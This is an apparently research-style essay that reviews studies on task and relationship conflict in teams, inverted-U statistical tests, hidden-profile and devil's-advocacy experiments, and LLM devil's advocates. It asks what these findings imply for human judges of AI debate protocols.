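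Jehn may therefore have been right about task conflict that stays impersonal. When de Wit and colleagues adjusted statistically for relationship and process conflict, the relation between task conflict and performance became positive, at 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.29). *Why and how power disparity harm team performance* is a single study of teams in which task and relationship conflict were, unusually, almost unrelated (0.02). Task conflict went with slightly better performance (0.13) and relationship conflict with worse (−0.31).

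Such teams are uncommon, since task and relationship conflict had an average correlation of 0.54 in both earlier meta-analyses. Top management teams may be better at keeping the two separate. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of +0.09 with performance in these teams, compared with −0.21 in teams lower in the organization. However, Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between top management teams and other teams.

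The comparisons are also between studies rather than between teams. De Wit and colleagues warn that even if task conflict looks worse in studies where the two kinds go together, a particular team with a lot of both won't necessarily do worse than another.

Some of the overlap may come from the questionnaire. Jehn's questions are about "disagreements" and "conflicts," while a newer scale is about debates and discussions. In studies that used the newer scale, the correlation between task and relationship conflict was 0.60 lower, according to the *Online Appendix*. People may call an argument a conflict mainly when it was unpleasant, so the older questionnaire may count some personal friction as task conflict. Studies with the newer scale also found a more positive relation with performance, but that difference was not significant before correction for unreliability.

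### How an argument about the work becomes personal

*When Task Conflict Becomes Personal* (Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a disagreement about the task can become a relationship conflict. Suppose Ana, at the travel agency, has recommended Bali, and Ben says the passport won't arrive in time. Ana may wrongly think he wants to make her look bad. Or she may identify with her recommendation, so that an objection to Bali feels like an objection to her. Either way, she becomes defensive and dismisses Ben's next suggestion. Ben does the same to her, and the conflict is now personal, though they haven't settled whether the passport will arrive in time.

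Trust makes this less likely, because Ana is more willing to take the objection at face value. Once friction starts, it can linger and make the next disagreement worse.

Günter and colleagues surveyed 60 health care teams three times and found that task conflict predicted growing relationship conflict only in teams whose members thought the team was performing poorly. They argue that people identify more with a successful team, so they try harder to stop an argument from damaging it.

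### Do failing teams argue more?

Some of the negative correlation between conflict and team performance may arise because poor performance causes conflict, as De Dreu and Weingart suggested in their 2003 meta-analysis. A failing team has to reconsider its strategy, which creates task conflict, and its members may blame each other, which creates relationship conflict. Every study in the meta-analysis measured conflict as it occurred, and none randomly assigned some teams to have more conflict, which would have separated cause from effect.

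In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, the predicted correlation between conflict and performance was −0.17 when researchers measured both at the same time, and −0.03 when they measured performance later. We would expect this difference if poor performance causes conflict, or if a bad mood affects people's answers about both. But the difference disappeared after accounting for other features of the studies. Measuring performance later also doesn't fully solve the problem, because a team that was already performing poorly when conflict was measured may still be performing poorly later.

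The correlation depended more reliably on who rated performance. The predicted correlation was −0.26 when members rated their own team and −0.08 when the measure came from elsewhere, and this gap remained after the same adjustments. Members always rated conflict themselves, because Yuan and colleagues excluded studies in which outside observers rated it. A member who is fed up with the team can easily report both more conflict and worse performance.

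A hard problem can also cause both disagreement and failure. Suppose half of all teams get an easy problem and half get a hard one. Members disagree in 20% of the teams with the easy problem and 80% of the teams with the hard one. Disagreement raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points in both cases:

| Problem | Teams that disagree | Success if they agree | Success if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
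| Easy | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| All teams | 50% | 72% | 58% |

Disagreement helps on both the easy and the hard problem, but teams that disagree succeed less often overall because most of them have the hard one. A survey that doesn't measure difficulty would therefore show a negative correlation between disagreement and success. The same thing can happen with AI advisers, which are more likely to disagree on hard cases. Debate experiments can avoid this by randomly assigning judges to see either a debate or a single consultant on the same questions.

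### What carries over to an outside judge

The travel agency's client listens to Ana and Ben and chooses a destination. Unlike Ana and Ben, the client hasn't recommended either destination and doesn't have to work with a colleague who disagreed afterward. The client's question also has a right answer, at least about the passport.

Jehn expected task conflict to make teams examine their work more closely, and that benefit should carry over to a judge who hears AI critics disagree. Ben's objection gives Ana a reason to find out about expedited passports, and the client learns about them even if Ana and Ben are no longer speaking. The benefit may even be larger for a judge, who may be able to settle the matter by checking one fact, while a team arguing over strategy may have no such fact to check. But team members can add what they know themselves, whereas a judge who knows little about the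 subject depends on the critics to mention what matters.

The damage that disagreement does to working relationships is mostly not a concern with AI debaters. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict correlated at −0.45 with trust within the team and −0.31 with members' commitment to it. Lower trust and commitment matter when people have to carry out a decision together, and they probably contribute to the negative results for team effectiveness. Two AI debaters can oppose each other on every point without making the judge's next decision any harder, so the −0.21 for effectiveness is a poor estimate of how disagreement affects a judge's accuracy.

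Defensiveness should matter less too, because a judge who hasn't taken a position has nothing to defend. It can still matter if the judge gave an answer before hearing the critics or already held a strong belief on the subject. The judge can then take an objection to that view personally, as Ana did when Ben objected to Bali.

Disagreement can also help teams in a way that may not carry over to a judge. Sinha and colleagues think that when only a few members see a conflict, they will raise it carefully, because they are outnumbered and need the others' cooperation. On this account, the majority doesn't feel attacked and is more willing to consider the point. A second study, of teams at a financial company, supported part of the account. Supervisors gave higher ratings to teams where only a few members saw a conflict, and more open and reflective discussion helped explain why. An AI debater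 rewarded for winning has no similar reason to be careful. A protocol would have to create one, for example by having the critics work together to narrow their disagreement.

The demands that conflict makes on a team's attention apply in part to a judge. De Dreu and Weingart attribute their negative results to conflict taking mental effort away from the task, especially a complex one. A judge doesn't have to manage the quarrel, but does have to follow it and remember which claims each side made and which the other side answered. More critics and longer exchanges add to that work. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a little conflict may help a team before the effort becomes too great, but we can't tell from an average correlation where that point is, or whether it exists.

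## Whether a moderate amount is best for teams

A correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. If some disagreement helps a team but a lot of it hurts, the correlation between task conflict and performance can be close to zero even though the amount of disagreement matters a great deal. Several researchers have therefore looked for this inverted-U pattern.

### Studies that found a curve

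Carsten De Dreu, a co-author of the 2003 meta-analysis, reported the best-known evidence in *When Too Little or Too Much Hurts* (2006), which describes two studies of work teams. In the first, teams with moderate task conflict were more innovative than teams with little or a lot. The second found the same pattern for task conflict but not for relationship conflict, which fits Jehn's view that only disagreement about the work can help. It also found that moderate task conflict made teams less likely to reach their short-term goals.

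Jehn's 1995 study of 105 work groups and management teams suggested that the best amount of disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement about the work hurt groups with very routine tasks, but it did no harm in groups with non-routine tasks and sometimes helped them.

Jiing-Lih Farh, Cynthia Lee and Crystal Farh studied 71 project teams in the Greater China service division of a multinational IT company for *Task conflict and team creativity* (2010). The 422 team members rated task conflict from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the project managers rated how creative their teams were. Creativity rose with task conflict up to a score of 2.8 and then fell, according to a 2012 summary with the same title from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

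The curve depended on how far along the teams were. Farh and colleagues divided the teams at the average stage of completion, 57.6%. Among teams that hadn't reached it, creativity peaked at a task conflict score of about 2.6. Among the rest, task conflict had no relation to creativity. Farh and colleagues think disagreement is more useful early on, when a team is still choosing its strategy and has time to explore new ideas. But the study compared different teams, with only about 35 in each group, so it doesn't show that the effect of conflict changed within any one team.

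Bang and Park (2015), in *The double-edged sword of task conflict*, studied a larger sample of 5,579 employees in 153 teams at a South Korean manufacturer. Task conflict had a curved relation with actual team performance, but perceived performance fell linearly as conflict rose. People can therefore misjudge how conflict affects their team's results. Similarly, a judge might feel less sure after a heated debate but answer more accurately.

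These studies usually call the effect "curvilinear," which can mean a plateau as well as an inverted U. *A Contingency Model of Top Management Teams' Task Conflict and Organizational-Level Outcomes* (2025) used data from 555 top managers at 111 South Korean organizations. The gains from task conflict leveled off, and they appeared only where the managers worked closely together as a team. A plateau like this would give a manager no reason to worry about too much disagreement.

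De Dreu soon became less optimistic. In *The vice en virtue of workplace conflict* (2008), he wrote that many authors, himself included, had suggested that conflict can benefit an organization, but that the support for this conclusion was rather weak. He wrote that the benefits appear only under "an exceedingly narrow set of circumstances."

### Why a little might help and a lot might hurt

Suppose everyone at a travel agency believes that getting a passport takes two months. Since nobody disagrees, they don't check, and the agency sends a client without a passport to Alaska instead of abroad. A single objection would be enough to make someone look up expedited service. But if the staff also argue about visas, hotels, the weather and the exchange rate, they may forget the passport question before anyone checks.

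Farh and colleagues give the usual explanation for an inverted U. They argue that disagreement exposes people to other perspectives, especially when a minority openly opposes the majority, but that too much of it makes people less able to take in and evaluate information. People may also lose sight of the goal or get frustrated at the lack of progress. De Dreu and Weingart made a similar argument in 2003, drawing on Carnevale and Probst's work on cognitive load.

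Whether these two effects produce an inverted U depends on their sizes. Suppose the first objection adds 8 points of benefit for the team, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, because the important problems come up early. Suppose each objection also takes attention worth 3 points. The net benefit is then 5 points after one objection, 6 after two, 5 after three and 3 after four, so two objections are best. If each objection takes attention worth only half a point, the net benefit is 7.5, 11, 12.5 and 13, still rising at the fourth. A judge who can reread a transcript and take notes may need much less attention per objection than someone in a meeting, so the best amount for a team could be too little for a judge.

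Researchers have mostly inferred the overload from the drop in performance. De Dreu's second study did measure a step in between, and found that task conflict affected innovation through collaborative problem solving, or how much the members worked through problems together. But members might stop doing this because they are overloaded, annoyed with each other or short of time. *The curvilinear effect of task conflict on idea generation* (2019) tested a different step, task reflexivity, which is roughly how much people stop to think about their goals and methods. That doesn't measure overload either. A more direct test would check how many of their colleagues' arguments people can remember, or give some teams more time and see whether the peak moves to a higher level of conflict.

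One of Bang and Park's results is hard to reconcile with the overload explanation. Task conflict predicted better actual performance when job demand was high and worse performance when it was low. If conflict hurts performance by using up people's attention, it should hurt those with demanding jobs first. Demanding jobs may also be less routine, in which case the result fits Jehn's argument that disagreement is more useful on non-routine work.

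Whether the drop would also occur with AI critics depends on its cause, because they can overload a judge but have no working relationship with the judge to damage.

### Creative teams and correct answers

These studies measured innovation, creativity or general performance. None measured whether a team got the right answer to a question, which is what matters for a judge.

The best amount of disagreement could easily be different for a team than for a judge. If a third travel agent objects to both destinations and proposes Portugal, the team has become more creative, but a judge who has to choose between Alaska and Bali just has more to read. A team doing creative work can also benefit from one very good idea among many bad ones, whereas a judge who hears many bad arguments may believe one. De Dreu's finding about short-term goals is another reason for caution about applying results from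 teams to judges, since choosing the right answer to a set question is arguably closer to meeting a short-term goal than to inventing something.

The evidence is inconsistent even for innovation. In the introduction to their meta-analysis of team innovation, Hülsheger and colleagues (2009) cited one study that found a correlation of +0.56 between task conflict and innovation and another that found −0.41. Yuan and colleagues found no significant positive average relation between task conflict and any aspect of team performance, including innovativeness. An inverted U could explain such mixed results if some studies sampled mostly teams below the peak and others mostly teams above it, but so could many other differences between the studies.

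### Telling an inverted U from a plateau

The usual quadratic test for an inverted U checks only whether the squared term is negative and significant, so a plateau can pass it. The invented numbers below give an example.

| Task conflict score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, inverted U | 50 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| Performance, plateau | 50 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| Quadratic fitted to the plateau | 50.4 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 |

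In the plateau row, performance never falls. But the best-fitting quadratic is

*y* = 68 + 4.8(*x* − 3) − 2(*x* − 3)²,

which peaks at a conflict score of 4.2 and then declines. The squared term is negative and significant (*p* = .014), even with only five data points. A researcher who looked only at the squared term would advise teams to keep conflict below 4.2, when in fact going higher costs them nothing.

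The fitted curve falls at the end because a quadratic has to be symmetrical. Simonsohn notes that a quadratic can also miss a real inverted U, however large the sample. Some researchers use a stricter version of the test, which also checks the slope at each end of the fitted curve. Simonsohn points out that it is valid only if the true relation is quadratic, which nobody can verify.

The two-lines test, which estimates a separate slope on each side of a break point, finds no inverted U in the plateau example because performance never falls. The test also works when the true relation is curved, because each line estimates the average slope on its side. The lines don't have to meet. Forcing them to would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other, and the test would then find inverted Us that aren't there.

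The difficult part is choosing where to put the break. *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking*, an earlier post on the same blog, put it at the peak of the fitted quadratic. Simonsohn's later simulations found that this was the least powerful of the two-line methods he compared, meaning that it most often missed a real inverted U. His current procedure, which he calls "Robin Hood," moves the break so that the line with weaker evidence gains data from the line with stronger evidence. If 50 teams show a clear rise and 10 show an uncertain fall, moving the break to the left gives the falling line more teams. *twolines*, a program that runs the test, works in three steps:

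1. It fits a flexible smooth curve to the data and finds the highest point away from the ends (or the lowest, for an upright U).
2. It starts from that point and uses the Robin Hood procedure to set the break.
3. It estimates the two slopes in a single regression that allows a jump at the break.

Soon after Simonsohn published the test, a reader named Yair Heller found a case in which it wrongly detected a U-shaped relationship about 20% of the time, because the data were noisier on one side of the break than on the other. Using standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem.

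De Dreu, Farh and colleagues, and Bang and Park all published before this test existed, when researchers relied almost entirely on quadratic regression. Their curves may be real, but they still need to be tested this way, and samples of this size make the test hard to pass. If 15 of the 71 teams in the study by Farh and colleagues were above the break, the correlation between conflict and creativity among those 15 would have to be about −0.51 for the decline to be significant on its own. With 35 teams above the break, it would have to be about −0.33. Both are much stronger than the average correlations in this literature, so the test would probably miss a real but modest decline.

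### What an average correlation can hide

The meta-analyses don't settle whether a moderate amount of conflict is best, because a correlation can miss an inverted U completely. In the inverted-U row of the table, performance varies by 20 points as conflict goes from 1 to 5, but its correlation with conflict is exactly zero because the rise at low conflict cancels the fall at high conflict.

The correlation is different in a study that covers only part of the range. It is +0.96 among teams with scores from 1 to 3 and −0.96 among teams with scores from 3 to 5. Real correlations would be much weaker, because real teams vary for many other reasons. A meta-analysis that pooled equal numbers of these two kinds of study would report an average near zero with a wide spread around it. Yuan and colleagues' average of −0.09, with its wide credibility interval, is therefore compatible with an inverted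 U, but also with task conflict simply helping in some settings and hurting in others.

These two explanations make different predictions. The inverted U in the table follows the equation

*y* = 70 − 5(*x* − 3)²,

so its slope at any point is 30 − 10*x*. Around a conflict score of 2, one more point of conflict adds about 10 points of performance. Around 4, it removes about 10. If the same curve held everywhere, studies of teams with more conflict on average should find a more negative relation between conflict and performance.

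Yuan and colleagues compared 172 samples in this way and found the opposite. The relation was less negative in samples with more task conflict (*b* = 0.61, *p* < .01). They converted all questionnaire scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on a five-point questionnaire corresponds to 0.25. The predicted correlation is therefore about 0.15 higher for a sample with an average score of 3 than for one with an average of 2.

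They had expected this result. They reasoned that teams used to uniformity find disagreement threatening and handle it badly, while teams that often disagree have learned to work through it. If so, the amount of conflict a team can benefit from depends on how much it is used to.

A statistical explanation was also possible, because scores hardly vary when nearly every team in a sample reports very little conflict, and this weakens any correlation. The effect of the average remained when the *Online Appendix* took the spread of scores into account (*b* = 0.47, this time using correlations uncorrected for measurement error). The *Online Appendix* also fitted a curve, in which the relation between conflict and performance was negative in low-conflict samples and began to improve only once the average score passed 2.30 out of 5. An inverted U with a peak at 2.8, as in the study by Farh and colleagues,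 would instead make the relation positive in those samples. But the 2.30 comes from a squared term, so, like the turning points from the other quadratics, it may not be real.

The main coefficient also fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant (*p* = .26) when Yuan and colleagues included other features of the studies, such as the kind of performance measured and how closely task conflict was tied to relationship conflict. This analysis had only 116 samples, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.20 to 0.72, includes the original 0.61, zero, and the mildly negative values expected from a shallow inverted U.

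Even a precise estimate from comparing averages between studies would be weak evidence, because samples with more conflict also differ in many other ways. For example, Yuan and colleagues found that task and relationship conflict were less closely linked in samples with more task conflict. Disagreement may do less harm in those samples because it is less personal, rather than because there is more of it.

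The scores may also mean different things at different workplaces. People probably judge whether they disagree "often" by what they are used to, so a 3 at a quiet accounting firm could describe less arguing than a 2 at a newspaper. Each workplace could then have its own inverted U, with a peak near its own normal level, and comparing the workplaces' averages would not reveal it. A sample's average also doesn't show how far its teams are from the peak, since a 2.8 could come from teams that are all close to it or from teams far away on both sides.

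A stronger test would collect the team-by-team data from many of these studies and run the two-lines test within each one. That would compare teams that work in similar settings and answered the same questions, and combining the results would give enough teams at the high end to detect a modest fall. It still wouldn't show that too much conflict causes the fall, because the teams that argue most may have the hardest problems. Testing the cause requires an experiment that controls how much disagreement people hear.

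## Experiments that put dissent into human decisions

### Groups whose members know different things

Researchers can create disagreement by controlling what each member of a group knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many good points as either rival. But in most groups each member read only part of the information. This is one version:

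| Candidate | Good points in total | Bad points in total | Good points each member read | Bad points each member read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

B looks best to someone who has read only this much. But each member read a different two of A's eight good points, so together the four knew all of them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because people can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

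When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 18% when there was a hidden profile. Discussion didn't correct the mistake. In the version shown above, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterward. Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact four people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows, and that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

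Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave two members information favoring B and the other two information favoring C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of those in which everyone's information favored B, though the difference was not significant. But the information didn't reliably produce the intended preferences. All seven hidden-profile groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

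In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. No group found the best candidate when all its members began with the same preference, and only 5% did when one member differed from the other two. When all three members began with different preferences, 50% found the best candidate. But with only three candidates, one member of each of these groups must already have preferred the best one.

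Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, added a fourth candidate so that three people could all disagree and all be wrong. Students read about four pilots applying to an airline and privately chose one. The experimenters then put them into groups of three according to their choices, so the disagreement was sincere.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
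|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagree, and nobody prefers the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one prefers the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most interesting because disagreement helped even though nobody started out right. It is also the least certain result. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report *p* = .044 for the difference between the first two rows, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .065. The benefit of having one member who is right is much clearer (*p* = .001), but some of it could come from the people themselves, since the experimenters couldn't choose at random who would see through the misleading information.

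This experiment also varied the amount of disagreement. Groups in which two members agreed and one differed were right 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.9% for groups in which all three differed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −20 to +21 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizable effect in either direction despite the apparent plateau.

Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people talk more. Groups that disagreed spent 26 minutes on the decision, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Members of one group that agreed from the start only told each other whom they preferred, without mentioning any facts about the pilots. Groups in which all three members disagreed brought up more information than groups with a single dissenter (74% compared with 67%), but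 they didn't make better decisions.

A judge who hears two AI critics argue over two possible answers is closest to the third row, because one critic must be defending the right answer. The second row can arise only when there are more than two answers. The comparison also depends on what the critics know. These groups had facts to pool, whereas critics that have all read the same document may have nothing new to tell each other, though they can still tell the judge something new if the judge hasn't read it.

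### Attacking a plan or proposing a rival one

Management researchers have tested procedures that create disagreement on purpose. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup develops an opposing plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two. Researchers usually compare these methods with consensus, in which the group talks freely until it agrees, or with having managers rely on their staff's analyses and proposals, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the expert approach. Devil's advocacy is much like a written critique, dialectical inquiry is much like a debate, and the expert approach is like consultancy with a consultant who is trying to be right.

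In the best-known comparison, published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups using consensus. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at exposing the assumptions behind a plan. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

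*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) looked at why the conflict methods did better. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations than their own members averaged individually, so the methods seem to make better use of members' abilities. That standard is fairly easy to meet, since a group can beat its average member just by deferring to its best one.

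Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 review as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude that past research found both techniques better than the expert approach.

The ranking of the two techniques is less settled. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business simulation game. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants were also most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, contrary to the earlier finding that conflict makes people less happy with the process.

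The main limit on applying these results to a judge is that business strategy questions have no known correct answer, so someone has to rate the recommendations. A group that has just debated two opposing plans may write a more thorough recommendation without choosing a better option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also object that these techniques give the discussion set roles and steps, and that this structure could explain the benefit. An experiment could test this by giving a group the same steps without asking anyone to disagree.

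### Does it matter whether the dissenter means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments behind this view. Each participant considered a compensation case and exchanged arguments with three others, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some conditions the third, person B, argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases. Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

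In this research, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate believed the assigned position and that another did not, but they did not know what the third believed. This time the measure was the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates. Even the advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, so the role itself seems to weaken an argument.

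In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, while you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that listeners may be reasoning correctly when they give the same words less weight coming from a devil's advocate, since only sincere dissent is evidence in itself. But this doesn't explain why people would respond to a devil's advocate by strengthening their original view.

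In most AI debates the judge knows that the protocol assigned the positions, so those debates resemble the devil's advocate condition. But the results don't show that assigned dissent leads to more wrong answers. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a more creative solution isn't necessarily a better one. The question of how much compensation someone deserves also has no demonstrably right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did count right answers, but all the disagreement in their groups was sincere, so their results don't show how well groups would have done with assigned disagreement.

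Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also doubt that findings about people who read a dissenting opinion alone apply to groups that discuss one. This is less of a problem for AI oversight, because a person who reads arguments alone and then decides is doing roughly what a judge does.

### One dissenter against a majority

Dissent can also help people resist a majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was the same length as another. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

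Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees people from that power even if the challenger is wrong.

This is a large effect for so little disagreement, but it doesn't carry over easily to a judge of AI critics. Asch's participants could see the right answer and only had to say it. A judge who can't tell which answer is right doesn't have that advantage. The majority was also wrong on every round that Asch counted, so any increase in independence made people more accurate. But a 4–1 majority of reasonably accurate, independent AI advisers is very likely to be right, so a judge who ignores the four because one dissents will usually be worse off.

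*Spurious consensus and opinion revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) tested how people handle conflicting advice when nobody is pressuring them. Participants estimated the calories in foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. Some saw estimates sampled independently, which tended to conflict. Others saw estimates sampled in a way that made them agree more than independent ones would. The second group was more confident and less accurate. People took agreement as a sign of accuracy and paid too little attention to where it came from. A judge would make the same mistake by trusting five copies of one AI adviser because they vote 5–0.

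Disagreement also seems to reduce confidence within groups. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups were less overconfident when their members had disagreed beforehand. Some doubt makes an overconfident judge better calibrated, but a judge who was already unsure may start to doubt a majority that deserves trust.

### Language models as devil's advocates

People often play devil's advocate badly. They may argue weakly for something they don't believe or worry about being disliked for it. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as devil's advocate with 120 groups of two or three people. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Before the discussion, a separate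 AI model gave its own prediction.

The devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, came in four versions. It opposed either the AI model's prediction or the majority of the group, and it either posted three objections at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion. Only the version that opposed the AI model and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), which is roughly 7 percentage points at most. This is weak evidence, because the *p*-value was .047 and correcting for the four comparisons would raise it to about .19.

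Chiang and colleagues had trained the AI model on biased data, so that it did badly on Black defendants with relatively few prior crimes. It was right about only 37.5% of these cases in the experiment. No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced groups' reliance on the model's wrong predictions in these cases, where an objection should have been most useful. Most of the gain came from the other cases.

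The design also made constant opposition less harmful than usual. The AI model was right in only about 56% of all cases, so a devil's advocate that always opposed it argued for the right answer in the other 44%. Against a model that is right 90% of the time, the same devil's advocate would argue for the wrong answer in 90% of cases.

The most accurate groups, whose devil's advocate kept opposing the AI model, gave their own performance the lowest average rating, 4.1 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.8 against 4.4). A developer who chose an oversight method by asking people how helpful they found each one could easily reject the one that worked best.

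In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an AI that opposed the group's majority, as devil's advocates traditionally do, had no measurable effect. One possible reason is that people easily dismiss an AI they know is there to object. The study had 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." The seniors, who could influence the junior's pay, received instructions that favored a safe option, while the junior's instructions favored a bold one. The groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

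In one condition, an AI posted counterarguments every eight messages. This raised juniors' satisfaction with the outcome by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, though the decisions hardly changed. In another, juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. This was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe speaking up than with no AI (by 1.4 points), and several said the group had ignored their points. One senior said the messages carried less weight because they didn't come from a person. The juniors' sincere objections had looked like ones the AI was assigned to make, and the seniors discounted them. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors were wrong to discount the objections.

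*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that an AI devil's advocate has an inverted-U effect, because too much challenge overloads people and sours the discussion. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. Chiang and colleagues' results don't fit it especially well, since the version that produced the longest discussions also produced the most accurate decisions, but their study didn't test enough levels of challenge to find a peak.

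Two larger experiments returned to hidden profiles, which do have a right answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, which encouraged quieter members to speak and kept track of pros and cons but never argued for an option. These groups shared more information but didn't choose the best city significantly more often. Human facilitators made no significant difference either.

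Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, also gave their AI facilitator a devil's advocate role. In this experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three job candidates. The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5 and didn't know who the best candidate was, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 32.6% without the facilitator and 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

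Córdova and colleagues never tested the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and prompts, so we can't tell whether it explains the difference between the two results. The groups also started from different positions. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, every member's information favored the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one person in each group had reason to prefer the right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found success rates of 7% and 62% in groups that differed in much the same way, without any AI. The AI facilitator may work mainly by helping a group use disagreement its members already have.

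Some of the improvement may also reflect more agreement rather than more accuracy. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a 2–1 vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with the facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether or not they chose the best candidate. If many unaided groups had a correct majority and one holdout, the facilitator could have raised the success rate just by persuading the holdout.

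## Debates in which the judge lacks information

In the hidden-profile experiments, the people who knew the facts also made the decision. In the debate experiments, the debaters had read a text, but the judge who had to answer a question about it hadn't read all of it.

The main experiments with human judges all use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Careful readers agree on the answers, so researchers know which debater is right. Because the stories are fiction, a judge can't rely on general knowledge to answer the questions.

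### Short arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue either for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. They released data on 1,472 questions. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story themselves in that time.

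About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The pattern was similar on the other questions. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterward, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

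One possible explanation was that neither side had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for this answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The writer's rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

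Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. They were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after. On questions where they had only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. (They could also abstain, so the remaining answers weren't all wrong.)

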